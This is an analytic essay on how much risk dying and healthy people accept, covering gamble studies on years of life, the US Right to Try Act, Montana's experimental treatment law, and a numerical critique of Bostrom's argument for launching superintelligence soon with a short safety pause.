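In *Risk Attitude in Gambles with Years of Life*, Verhoef, De Haan and Van Daal (1994) presented 30 women from the general population with gambles between two equally likely lengths of life. For each gamble, the women named the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed number of years they would value just as much. Someone who values an even chance of zero or four years as much as three guaranteed years is risk-seeking, because the gamble averages only two years.

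When a gamble offered a short life on average, most of the women were risk-seeking, and as the average grew they became risk-averse. Verhoef and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each woman's answers and took its inflection point as her aspiration level, the length of life she hoped to reach. Below that level, people gamble to reach it. Older women had lower aspiration levels. The researchers thought the pattern might explain why patients choose risky treatments, though women did not have to be ill to take part.

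Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, tested prospect theory more closely and got a different answer. They recruited 80 business students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of the 73 who had understood the tasks. The students imagined having 30 more years in full health. In half of the main questions, drugs could lengthen that life. In the other half, a disease forced the students to take a drug that might shorten it, and they chose between losing a fixed number of years for sure and an even chance of losing more or fewer, up to 20.

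Most of the students did not gamble when facing a shorter life, although people often take risks to avoid losing money. Of the answers about losses, 52% were risk-averse, 42% risk-neutral and 6% risk-seeking, and the proportions for gains were nearly the same. Attema and colleagues classed a student as risk-seeking if at least five of seven answers were risk-seeking, and no student met that threshold for either gains or losses.

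One explanation they suggest is that running out of years may feel like approaching financial ruin. People who gamble to recover a small loss of money tend to become cautious when a further loss would wipe them out. If so, people with very little life left should be especially cautious, the reverse of what Verhoef and colleagues found. The students may instead have measured everything from death and so regarded any number of years as a gain. Attema and colleagues checked this by refitting their data with zero years as the reference point, and the fit was better for only one student.

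They also criticize the earlier study by Verhoef and colleagues for assuming an S-shaped curve instead of testing for one, and point out that the bend in such a curve need not be the point from which a person counts gains and losses. These criticisms undermine the idea of an aspiration level more than the shift in attitude, which was visible in the women's answers as the gambles got longer.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Attema and colleagues capped the losses at 20 years, partly because the possibility of immediate death had distorted answers in earlier research. Even the worst outcome left their hypothetical patients with ten years to live, which is far from the position of someone with advanced cancer. Their result is good evidence against applying prospect theory to life years in general, but it provides little evidence about gambles within a few months of death,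 where one might have expected Verhoef's women to take the most risk.

*Risk Preferences Over Health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2023) found some support for risk-seeking in a much larger sample of 1,144 American adults. They were surveyed about gambles over quality of life, on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (perfect health). On average, people were risk-seeking below 0.485 and risk-averse above it. However, the researchers had to leave out 397 people, over a third, who didn't answer a set of seven questions, always chose the gamble or always chose the certain outcome. Those people may include both the most determined gamblers and the most cautious, so it is hard to say which way leaving them out biased the average. The health changes also lasted only a year, after which everyone returned to perfect health, and a patient who expects to recover in a year has much more to protect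 than one who expects to die.

### Less to lose or a liking for risk

There is strong evidence, from studies using different methods over more than three decades, that people with little to lose accept more risk. Cancer patients accept smaller chances of benefit than healthy people do. Among patients offered a phase I trial, those who felt they had lost more health were more likely to join, and Agrawal's volunteers would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of death. The arithmetic gives people in this position a reason to accept more risk, so we don't have to suppose that illness has distorted their judgement.

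Whether dying people go further and prefer risk for its own sake remains disputed. The best evidence that they do is that 77% of Lakdawalla's patients chose the hopeful gamble, but the safe alternative meant knowing when they would die. Verhoef's women were risk-seeking for short survival, but the sample was only 30 women from the general population. Attema's students were clearly risk-averse, but they were young and had at least ten years left in every scenario. A better experiment would offer people who actually have months to live a choice between two treatments with the same average survival, one of them with a substantial chance of immediate death, without telling them when the safer one would fail. It would be hard to justify asking them, and sicker patients might decline to answer.

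The missing experiment matters less than one might think for judging whether a gamble is wise. If dying people turned out to love risk, people who didn't share that taste would have no reason to copy them. The acceptable-risk threshold is high for anyone, cautious or not, whose life expectancy is short enough and whose potential gain is large enough. A healthy person with 40 years left who takes a 50% risk of death for four and a half more years has made a bad bet, even if a dying patient accepted the same odds.

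## What the Right to Try law changed

A patient may be willing to accept a high risk, know the odds and still be unable to get an experimental drug. Supporters of the Right to Try Act, which Congress passed in 2018, mostly blamed the FDA for this. The Act removed the FDA from the decision but left the other parties' roles unchanged, so its record is a fair test of whether the supporters were right.

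### Who qualifies and who must agree

Under the *Right to Try Act of 2017*, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2021), a doctor must certify that the patient has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for the certificate. The patient, or a legal representative, must then consent in writing. Although the Act's heading refers to "terminal illness," the condition need only be life-threatening, so someone with several years left could qualify.

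The drug must have completed phase I and must not have FDA approval for any use. The company must still be trying to bring it to market, meaning it has applied for approval or is running a trial meant to supply the main evidence that the drug works. A drug is also ineligible if the FDA has put its trials on hold, so the agency can still block access indirectly.

These conditions probably make Right to Try a better gamble than joining a phase I trial. Doctors already have a dose they can use, and the company has decided the drug is worth testing further. Patients at that later stage are also much more likely to get a drug that the FDA eventually approves.

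If the patient and drug both qualify, the company doesn't need the FDA's permission and no ethics board has to review the plan. The patient must consent in writing, but the federal rules on what a consent form must contain don't apply, and the Act doesn't specify what the patient must be told first. The doctor keeps the certificate and doesn't have to send it to the FDA. The company still may not promote the drug as safe or effective, and may charge only its direct costs.

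Congress also tried to reassure companies. If a patient does badly on the drug, the FDA may not hold that against the company's application unless the director of the responsible FDA centre, or someone at least as senior, decides that the outcome is critical to judging safety. Manufacturers are not liable for supplying a drug in line with the Act. Doctors are liable only if they were grossly negligent, reckless or deliberately harmful, and nobody is liable for refusing to provide the drug.

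### The route that already existed

Expanded access existed before the Act and is still available. The two routes differ more in who reviews the treatment plan than in which patients they serve.

| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | Serious or immediately life-threatening | Life-threatening |
| Stage of the drug | Possibly no human trials yet | Phase I complete, company still seeking approval |
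| FDA permission | Needed | Not needed |
| Ethics review | Needed, though one board member can do it for a single patient | Not needed |
| Company's consent | Needed | Needed |
| Price | Direct costs only | Direct costs only |

Patients can get drugs at an earlier stage of development through expanded access, which the FDA supervises, than through Right to Try. Only expanded access lets a patient outside a trial be among the first people ever to take a drug.

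The FDA approves nearly all requests to give a single patient an experimental treatment. In fiscal years 2019 to 2023 it approved 17,806 of 17,964, or 99.1%, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). The rate was the same before the Act. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency had authorized 7,110 of 7,176 requests in fiscal years 2010 to 2015. It usually granted emergency requests over the phone and took a median of four days to decide the others.

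The 99% approval rate covers only requests that reach the FDA. Doctors normally approach the company first, so the figures leave out patients whom the company turns down. The rate also doesn't show that the FDA's review is a formality. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs NYU's working group on access to unapproved drugs, points out that the agency can see confidential data from a company's other trials and patients. It can require changes to a treatment plan, such as a safer dose, before approving it, and these cases count as approvals like any other.

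The form for a single patient takes only about 45 minutes, but in 2026 staff at St. Charles, an Oregon hospital, worked for months to get the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib to seven patients through expanded access. *St. Charles Offers Groundbreaking Pancreatic Cancer Medication*, the hospital's own account in Cascade Business News, credits the drug with raising life expectancy from six months to 13. The FDA approved the drug that August. One of the patients, a 78-year-old man who had run out of treatments, hoped for a year or two more with his wife, his workshop and his garden.

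### Twenty-one drugs and an unknown number of patients

Companies that supply drugs under Right to Try must report to the FDA each year on the doses, the number of patients, the uses and any serious harms they know of. The public gets much less information. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 products for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. In mid-2026, FactCheck.org reported no figures later than 2024. The total is 21 products, or fewer if any company supplied the same drug in more than one period.

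The 21 drugs could have gone to 21 patients or to several thousand. President Donald Trump, who signed the Act, has claimed repeatedly that it saved thousands of lives. Saving even 2,000 people would mean an average of about 95 per drug, which is very hard to believe of drugs that had not yet been approved. FactCheck.org asked the White House and the FDA how many patients had used the law. The White House gave no figure, and the FDA didn't answer, although companies must report that number to it. The Goldwater Institute, the Arizona think tank that promoted the law, said privacy laws prevent it from tracking use. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knows of only "a handful of reported cases".

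In all 21 entries, the FDA took no account of the patients' outcomes when it reviewed the drug. It never invoked the safety exception, and no company asked it to consider good results. That should reassure companies that fear a bad outcome, though 21 is a small number. It also means that patients who took these drugs added nothing to the formal evidence on whether the drugs work, whereas even a phase I volunteer who gets no benefit helps doctors find the dose.

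The FDA seems to have expected little use of the law. In its reporting rules, *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022), it estimated that companies would together spend about $5,300 a year preparing the reports.

### Why companies and doctors stay away

Companies developing a drug usually want FDA approval to sell it, which is worth far more to them than supplying a few patients early. Bateman-House says a large company in this position has no real incentive to bypass the agency when it gives patients the drug before approval. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have both said they support FDA oversight of this early use. Johnson & Johnson explains in its policy that the FDA may have safety data that nobody else has.

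Many doctors have similar doubts. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and only 14% had tried to use Right to Try. Barbara Bierer, a professor at Harvard Medical School, and her co-authors cited the survey in 2025 and argued that doctors hesitate partly because the Act removes ethical and regulatory checks. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes right-to-try laws for that reason, and some experts advise doctors to direct patients to expanded access instead.

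Still, about 33 oncologists (14% of 238) in one modest sample had tried to use a route that yielded 21 drugs in the whole country. Several may have asked for the same drug, and some may have confused the two routes, but doctors seem to have asked more often than companies agreed. One of the patients Congress named the Act after, a man with the paralysing disease ALS, still couldn't get treatment in 2019 because companies declined to provide it.

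The low figures are therefore poor evidence about how much risk dying patients will accept. The law removed the FDA's veto, but a willing patient still needs others to agree, including the company and a doctor. A company may refuse in order to protect its application, and a doctor may refuse because nobody else has checked the plan.

### Was the FDA the obstacle?

Lurie says that companies are far more likely than the FDA to refuse, and that the claim that the agency is the obstacle is untrue. Patricia Zettler, a law professor at Ohio State University who served in the Biden administration's health department, adds that removing a step almost everyone passes was unlikely to change much. When Lurie testified in 2016, he argued for keeping that step, saying that desperate patients need protection from unnecessary risks and from people who would exploit them.

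The Goldwater Institute takes credit for 41 state laws that preceded the federal one, says that Right to Try has a proven track record, and gives examples of patients on its website. But its main argument, as its president, Victor Riches, puts it, is that nobody should have to beg the government for permission to try to save their own life. If that is right, even one refusal by the FDA is an injustice, whatever the law's track record, and the 158 requests the agency did not approve in five years matter more than the 17,806 it did.

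Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute and until 2026 a visiting fellow at Goldwater, supported the Act and now thinks it failed. In Reason's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* he concedes that the critics were right about company reluctance and liability. He describes the FDA's figures as "uses", but they count drugs. He doesn't want to force companies to supply anyone. He thinks they hold back because the FDA still decides whether they may sell the drug, so they avoid anything that might annoy it. He would end the FDA's power to block drugs and have independent organizations assess them and publish their findings, leaving the choice to patients and their doctors.

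Singer and Lurie agree that companies do most of the refusing, but disagree about why. Singer's explanation is plausible, and the Act's protections for companies are some evidence for it. Congress protected companies from lawsuits and limited how the FDA could use bad outcomes, and they still stayed away. But the exception for outcomes critical to safety covers the event a company would fear most, a patient's unexpected death. If the FDA could no longer block sales, companies would lose most of that fear, but also their main reason for running large trials, which are how anyone finds out whether a drug that looked promising in phase I lengthens life.

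Singer and Bateman-House also agree, unexpectedly, that the Right to Try campaign helped by teaching people that they could get unapproved drugs. Singer adds that it pushed the FDA to simplify the expanded access form. Requests for single patients rose from roughly 1,200 a year in 2010–15 to 3,600 a year in 2019–23. The Act can't explain all of that increase, because the later period includes the pandemic, when doctors were looking for unproven drugs to give to Covid patients.

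### Treatments made for one person

In June 2026 Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona and Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin introduced a federal bill on individualized treatments, which doctors tailor to one patient's genes. Rossmann (2026) reports in *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* that it would cover people with severely debilitating as well as life-threatening diseases who have no approved options left. Seventeen states already have such laws. The FDA published draft guidance on individualized therapies in February 2026, but the bill's supporters want a statute because an agency can withdraw its guidance.

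These treatments don't fit the 2018 Act, which requires that other people have taken the drug first. A company can't run an ordinary phase I trial of a drug that suits only one person, so a law that covers such drugs has to drop or replace that requirement. The case for letting a patient be the first to take a drug is strong when the disease is fatal and the drug can help nobody else, because waiting would not produce more evidence. It is weaker for someone with a debilitating disease who would otherwise live for decades.

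### Montana's healthy patients

Montana has extended the right to try furthest beyond dying patients. Its first right-to-try law, in 2015, covered the terminally ill. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, an article on the pro-longevity site Lifespan.io, reports that the state removed the terminal-illness condition in 2023, with support from a group that lobbies for longer healthy lifespans. In 2025 legislators narrowly passed a second law that lets the state license "experimental treatment centers", and the rules for these clinics took effect on 25 July 2026. Niklas Anzinger, an entrepreneur who promotes radical life extension and helped draft the 2025 law, told the site that letting people qualify without a defined disease matters because medicine does not class ageing as a disease.

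Montana Code Annotated's *Patient requirements* (2025) says that a patient must have evaluated the approved options, have a recommendation from a health care provider, give informed consent, and have the provider's documents showing that these conditions are met. None of these conditions requires the patient to be ill. *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, reports that the treatments are in theory open to anyone who consents and can pay, including people who want unproven drugs to prevent disease.

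Most eligible drugs will have completed phase I, sometimes in as few as ten healthy people. Each clinic must set up or hire a review board, whose members must have no conflicts of interest involving the clinic. Anzinger's organization, Infinita, launched the first board. Companies pay Infinita $12,500 per application, and Infinita pays the members a flat fee from that money. The five members are an oncologist, three well-regarded specialists in ageing, and the philosopher Jessica Flanigan, known for defending people's right to medicate themselves. Anzinger says that Infinita will not influence their decisions. But other groups may start boards, and a clinic that chooses its own reviewers has some reason to choose lenient ones.

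Montana also lets companies profit by setting any price they choose. McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana’s post-Phase I drug access law* (2026) contrasts this with the two federal routes, which limit manufacturers to their direct costs. The chance to profit gives companies a motive to supply the drugs, which Right to Try lacked, and a financial interest in patients agreeing to take them.

Anzinger was surprised that most of the early interest came from companies working on cancer and neurodegenerative disease, but the first two applications were for hearing loss and a painful nerve condition. Stanley Kim, whose company makes the nerve drug, plans to sell it at cost and says that some of the patients who write to him are suicidal. Such patients may be desperate even with decades to live, and a calculation that counts only years of life would miss this. By 8 September 2026 the state had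 approved its first drug, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), and Anzinger expected ten or more applications over the following year.

Fear of the FDA has kept at least one company out of Montana's system. Thomas Joudinaud, who runs the French firm Ceres Brain Therapeutics, likes the system and thinks it would suit his drug, but he won't apply for now because a problem there could damage the firm's standing with the agency. Anzinger's colleagues asked the FDA to promise not to penalize companies that took part, but it only restated the federal Act. Singer's explanation applies here even though companies have a profit motive, because the FDA can still deter a company that it hasn't forbidden to do anything.

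Matt Kaeberlein, one of the ageing specialists on the board, defends the scheme as a middle way between the FDA's slow process and unregulated clinics abroad, with doctors, reviewers and data collection that those clinics often lack. A writer on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine argues that right-to-try laws were always meant to weaken the FDA, with dying patients as the excuse. Montana's history doesn't prove what the first campaigners intended, but it shows how the argument can be extended. Legislators accepted that dying people should be free to take large risks, and eight years later gave the same freedom to people who were not terminally ill.

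The freedom may extend that easily, but the risk worth taking depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose a drug has a 2% chance of adding five years of life. Under the break-even rule for treatments that may do nothing, a patient with six months left gains on average if the risk of immediate death is below 20% (0.02 × 5/0.5). A healthy person with 40 years left gains only if it is below 0.25% (0.02 × 5/40).

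A small phase I trial can provide nearly enough evidence about the risk of death for a dying patient, but very little for a healthy customer. If ten people take a drug and none of them dies, the true risk of death is probably below about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. To be equally sure that the risk is below 0.25%, doctors would need to see no deaths among about 1,200 people.

A healthy person has more life to lose than a dying patient, even though everyone alive has a fatal condition in Bostrom's sense. A healthy person would accept the dying patient's 20% risk, at the same 2% chance of success, only if the drug offered 400 extra years, and no drug available in Montana does.

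## Bostrom's surgery argument for building superintelligence

Bostrom argues that if superintelligence cured disease and reversed ageing, even healthy people could expect to live for about 1,400 years. He thinks even a high chance of extinction might be worth accepting for that.

Bostrom claims that a person alive today has a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. On his website he writes that this "becomes clear" once one counts both the benefits and the risks. In the forum version he writes "becomes plausible", which is the better wording because the claim depends on medical advances that nobody can yet check.

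Bostrom knows how much his argument depends on counting only existing people. *Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 paper, showed that if future people count, very long delays can be right when they reduce the risk of extinction. He also limits himself to what he calls "mundane" matters, which excludes aliens, theology and the moral status of digital minds. He recommends no policy, partly because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives.

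### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He assumes that everyone with superintelligence would keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by that rate, which gives about 1,400 years.

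The launch either kills everyone at once, with probability *x*, or succeeds. It raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The acceptable-risk threshold works the same way as for a dying patient, with different numbers. If ageing proves incurable and superintelligence adds only 20 years to a remaining life expectancy of 40, the threshold falls to 33%.

The general version uses yearly death rates and the quality of life. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now raises expected quality-adjusted life when

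*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom works out the threshold for several cases.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Threshold if people then live 1,400 years | Threshold if they live 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

When a forum commenter took the model to imply that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that it shows only that a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. The model leaves out, among other things, that people value a thirteenth century of life less than the next decade.

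The model also assumes that the only alternative to success is a quick death. Another commenter worried about a near miss, in which the powerful control the AI and keep large numbers of people in permanent servitude. The formula can't represent this, because Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive. Suppose there is some chance that people live for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as the hoped-for life is good. Each percentage point of that chance lowers the threshold by two points, one because success is less likely and one because the bad life cancels out a good one. A 25% chance would lower the threshold from 97% to 47%.

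A third commenter suggested that perhaps only billionaires would get the longer life. If one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else stayed at 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the threshold would be 25%, but the other 99 would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom treats who would share in the benefits as mostly outside the scope of his paper.

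### The prize and the deadline

With a prize of 1,400 years, it hardly matters how soon a person would otherwise die. The thresholds below come from putting other life expectancies into Bostrom's formula and are not his own figures. The last column discounts future years by 3% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Prize of a 1,400-year life | Prize of 20 extra years | Prize of a 1,400-year life, discounted |
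|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 25% | 34% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% | 44% |
| 8 | 99% | 71% | 80% |

In the column for the undiscounted 1,400-year life, a young adult and someone in their eighties would accept almost the same risk, because what either could lose is tiny compared with the gain. When the gain is 20 years, the older person, with eight years left, can accept nearly three times the risk that the young adult can, a pattern familiar from cancer patients. So the surgery image is persuasive because the patient is close to death, while the 97% figure comes almost entirely from the size of the gain.

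Several commenters complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have made nearly every launch look good. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to show that life expectancy goes up even at high levels of risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. He added that in his fuller models an immediate launch isn't always best, even if people could live for a billion years.

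The arithmetic supports Bostrom. At a 3% discount, a 1,400-year life is worth 32.6 of today's years, and a life that never ended would be worth 33.3. But the same discount cuts the average person's threshold from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%, and the mild risk aversion he takes from health economics lowers it to about 61%. The 97% threshold is therefore for someone who cares as much about a year in the distant future as about next year, and few people do.

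The acceptable risk also depends on the kind of benefit. Bostrom describes *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare. The planner must decide how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of causing extinction every year. A 1% yearly chance, for example, would add up to about 10% over ten years and 33% over forty. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk.

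Jones and Robert Hall had given the reason in 2007. As people get richer, each extra dollar benefits them less, but another year of life keeps its value. In Jones's model the danger builds up for as long as the AI runs, while in Bostrom's it comes from a single launch, but in both the large tolerance for risk depends on AI's medical benefits. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

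### When waiting is worth it

Bostrom's timing model accounts for the possibility that waiting brings a more skilful surgeon. Safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year. People die at the rate m₀ until superintelligence is launched, and at the much lower rate m₁ after a successful launch.

Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. If the launch waits a year, a fraction m₀ of the population dies in the meantime, and each of those people had a 1 − P chance of a very long life. In return, P falls a little for everyone who is left. Waiting another year therefore pays for as long as P is falling, each year, by more than about m₀ × (1 − P). (The exact rule subtracts m₁, which is tiny.)

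Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40, or 2.5% a year. If the extinction risk is 20%, it has to fall by about two percentage points a year to justify waiting. Research that removes a tenth of the risk each year lowers it to 18% in the first year, which is just about enough, and the best wait in his table is only eight months.

The same rule gives the risk at which to stop waiting, (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If research removes half of the risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 3%. If it removes a tenth, the threshold is about 19%, and if it removes only a hundredth, about 69%. On this model, people whose safety research is going badly should launch at a risk others would find horrifying, because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain. Bostrom gives one case in which nobody should ever launch, where the risk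 is 99% and research makes no progress.

This is why the longest waits come when research is slow but not hopeless. They are also the most sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once, and a 3% discount changes this to a wait of 29 years. Discounting can also work the other way. People who expect a much better life after the launch, and who are impatient, want that life to start sooner. (A commenter who rebuilt the model found a misprint in the table. For a 95% risk and 1% progress the wait should be 31.4 years, where Bostrom has 14.3, and his own formula confirms the correction.)

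### A death rate three times too high

The harm from waiting depends on m₀, the annual death rate, and 2.5% is too high. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population.

Both numbers can be right because people don't die at a constant rate. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. For the choice between launching now and never launching, only the average number of years left matters, and 40 is a fair estimate. But waiting one more year means losing the people who die in that year, and the timing model uses a death rate more than three times the real one.

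The real rate is simple to put into the rule for waiting because every survivor in the model gets the same prize. The middle column shows Bostrom's results, and the last column shows a recalculation.

| Risk today, and share of it that research removes each year | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at 0.78% |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, half | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20%, a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
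| 20%, half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50%, a tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50%, half | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat overstated, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. Even so, with a 20% risk and moderate progress, the wait grows from months to about a decade.

Bostrom doesn't answer this in the appendices. He keeps the death rate, m₀, at one in 40 throughout, except in a section where the rate changes suddenly when AGI becomes available. There he tries doubling it to one in 20 and cutting it to one in 1,400. The real rate lies between one in 40 and one in 1,400, so these results at least show the direction of the effect. In a scenario where AGI already exists and the risk is 50%, the cut lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a risk of 20%, it makes no difference.

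Bostrom calls the effect limited, which is fair for his fuller models. With a 3% discount and a life twice as good after the launch, using the real death rate lengthens the best wait from nothing to a little over two years at a 20% risk and moderate progress, and from 6.7 years to 11 at a 50% risk. The correction is smaller in these models because the 3% discount reduces the value of waiting more than the deaths do. But this weakens his appeal to the 170,000 people who die every day, because once the real death rate is in the model, most of the reason to hurry is people's impatience for a better life.

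The daily death toll is still useful for estimating the harm of a delay. If a superintelligence would have ended most disease and ageing, postponing it by a year would lead to up to about 62 million more deaths. This changes little if the cures take ten years to arrive, because a launch one year later would still delay them by a year. Sixty-two million is about the number of people who die in a year now, or 0.78% of humanity. With a 20% chance of extinction, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the wait if it lowered that chance to about 19.4%. At the 2.5% rate, it would have to lower the chance to 18%.

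Commenters also objected that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates the chance that medicine will lengthen lives without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) would justify a later launch. But he pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he took as a reason for any pause to come late.

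In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI at the same personal risk of death as a wait of less than ten years today. Because the model doesn't include an estimate of how likely such advances are, it probably overstates the harm of waiting.

### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom sums up his proposal to hurry and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He bases it on a model with two phases. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research.

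Bostrom assumes that at this point the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is usually between a few months and a few years. It is very often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which the assumed progress slows. So the short pause mostly follows from the assumption that researchers will learn most of what they can soon after they get the system. He gives sensible reasons for expecting that, but no measurements.

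A short pause can also leave a lot of danger. If AGI existed today with a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety progress later slowed to 5% a year, the best pause would be 1.3 years. That would remove about half of the risk, but the launch would still have about a 26% chance of killing everyone, which is higher than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI, speeding up is often the best choice. If AGI would otherwise take 20 years, the best launch date is at least nine years ahead of schedule at every level of starting risk he tries, including 99%. Speeding up helps in the model because research goes fastest once the real system exists. In practice, this makes sense only if the developer then pauses, which one with close rivals may be unable to do.

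Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can detect a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Depending on the scenario, they shift the average launch date by up to two years in either direction and change the average risk at launch by less than four percentage points.

Most of Bostrom's arguments against longer pauses are not part of his models. He worries that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push development into military programmes. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, so that AI improved explosively once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These risks are plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them and mentions only briefly that a call for a pause could do good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research. These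 risks are better reasons to design a pause carefully than to avoid one.

### People who care about what comes after them

The person-affecting view drew the heaviest criticism in the forum discussion. One commenter compared it to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, since they too were all going to die. If they had, he said, humanity would probably be extinct by now.

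Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view as correct. He treats it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where several moral theories each have some influence, and he wanted to work out how that caucus would vote. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but he was answering a stronger claim than the critic had made. A government can care much less about the year 3000 than about next year and still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe.

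Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that existing people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He deferred the question of people wanting the world not to end to an analysis of extinction risk that he has not written. This is his weakest reply, because if existing people want humanity to continue, a view that counts only existing people should include that wish among their interests.

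Another commenter calculated how much a modest wish of this kind would change the choice. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the purely selfish choice in Bostrom's model is to wait eight months, which gives about 1,120 expected years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations would wait 11 years and expect about 1,008. The longer wait would lower the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%. Eleven years is also the best purely selfish wait in the recalculation with the real death rate.

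### Who should want an earlier launch

Bostrom argues that the best date for superintelligence varies from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want it sooner than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds. People who discount the future heavily should also want it sooner, provided they expect life to be much better once it arrives.

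The differences are very large. Someone with about eight years left has a yearly risk of death of around 12%. If research removes a tenth of the danger each year, the rule for waiting tells that person to accept a launch once the chance of extinction is below about 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Another year of waiting costs that person essentially no expected life, so any improvement in safety is worth waiting for. (A 20-year-old who is unhappy, or impatient for a richer world, might reasonably disagree.)

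Bostrom then argues that society should lean towards the people in a hurry. Prioritarians believe a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and he thinks the old and the sick are worse off because they have so little life left. He also points out that people in poor countries have less life left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

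An 80-year-old is not obviously worse off than a 20-year-old, having already had a long life. Bostrom rejects this reasoning with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. He thinks their claims to it are equal, even though the older one has already lived twice as long. That may be right, but both patients would die at the same age without the drug. An early launch that went wrong would kill a 20-year-old who could have expected another 60 years, in order to give an 80-year-old a chance at more than the 80 years already lived.

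Bostrom takes more seriously the idea that a life of about 70 years is complete, so that further years add little. If that were right, the best date for building superintelligence would be significantly later, and old people would have no special claim to having it sooner. He replies that extra years look unattractive at 80 because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people making decisions for them had expected them to give up more.

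That is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, and it fits the finding that some cancer patients would accept chemotherapy for a 1% chance of a cure. But the researchers asked the hospital patients only about trading away their own time, not anyone else's.

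## Consent and risks that fall on other people

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of live animal cells, tissues or organs into people, is the closest medicine comes to a dying person gambling with other people's lives. A cancer drug that goes badly wrong harms the patient who agreed to take it, but a pig organ might carry a virus that spreads to people who never agreed to the risk.

### A pig kidney in Boston

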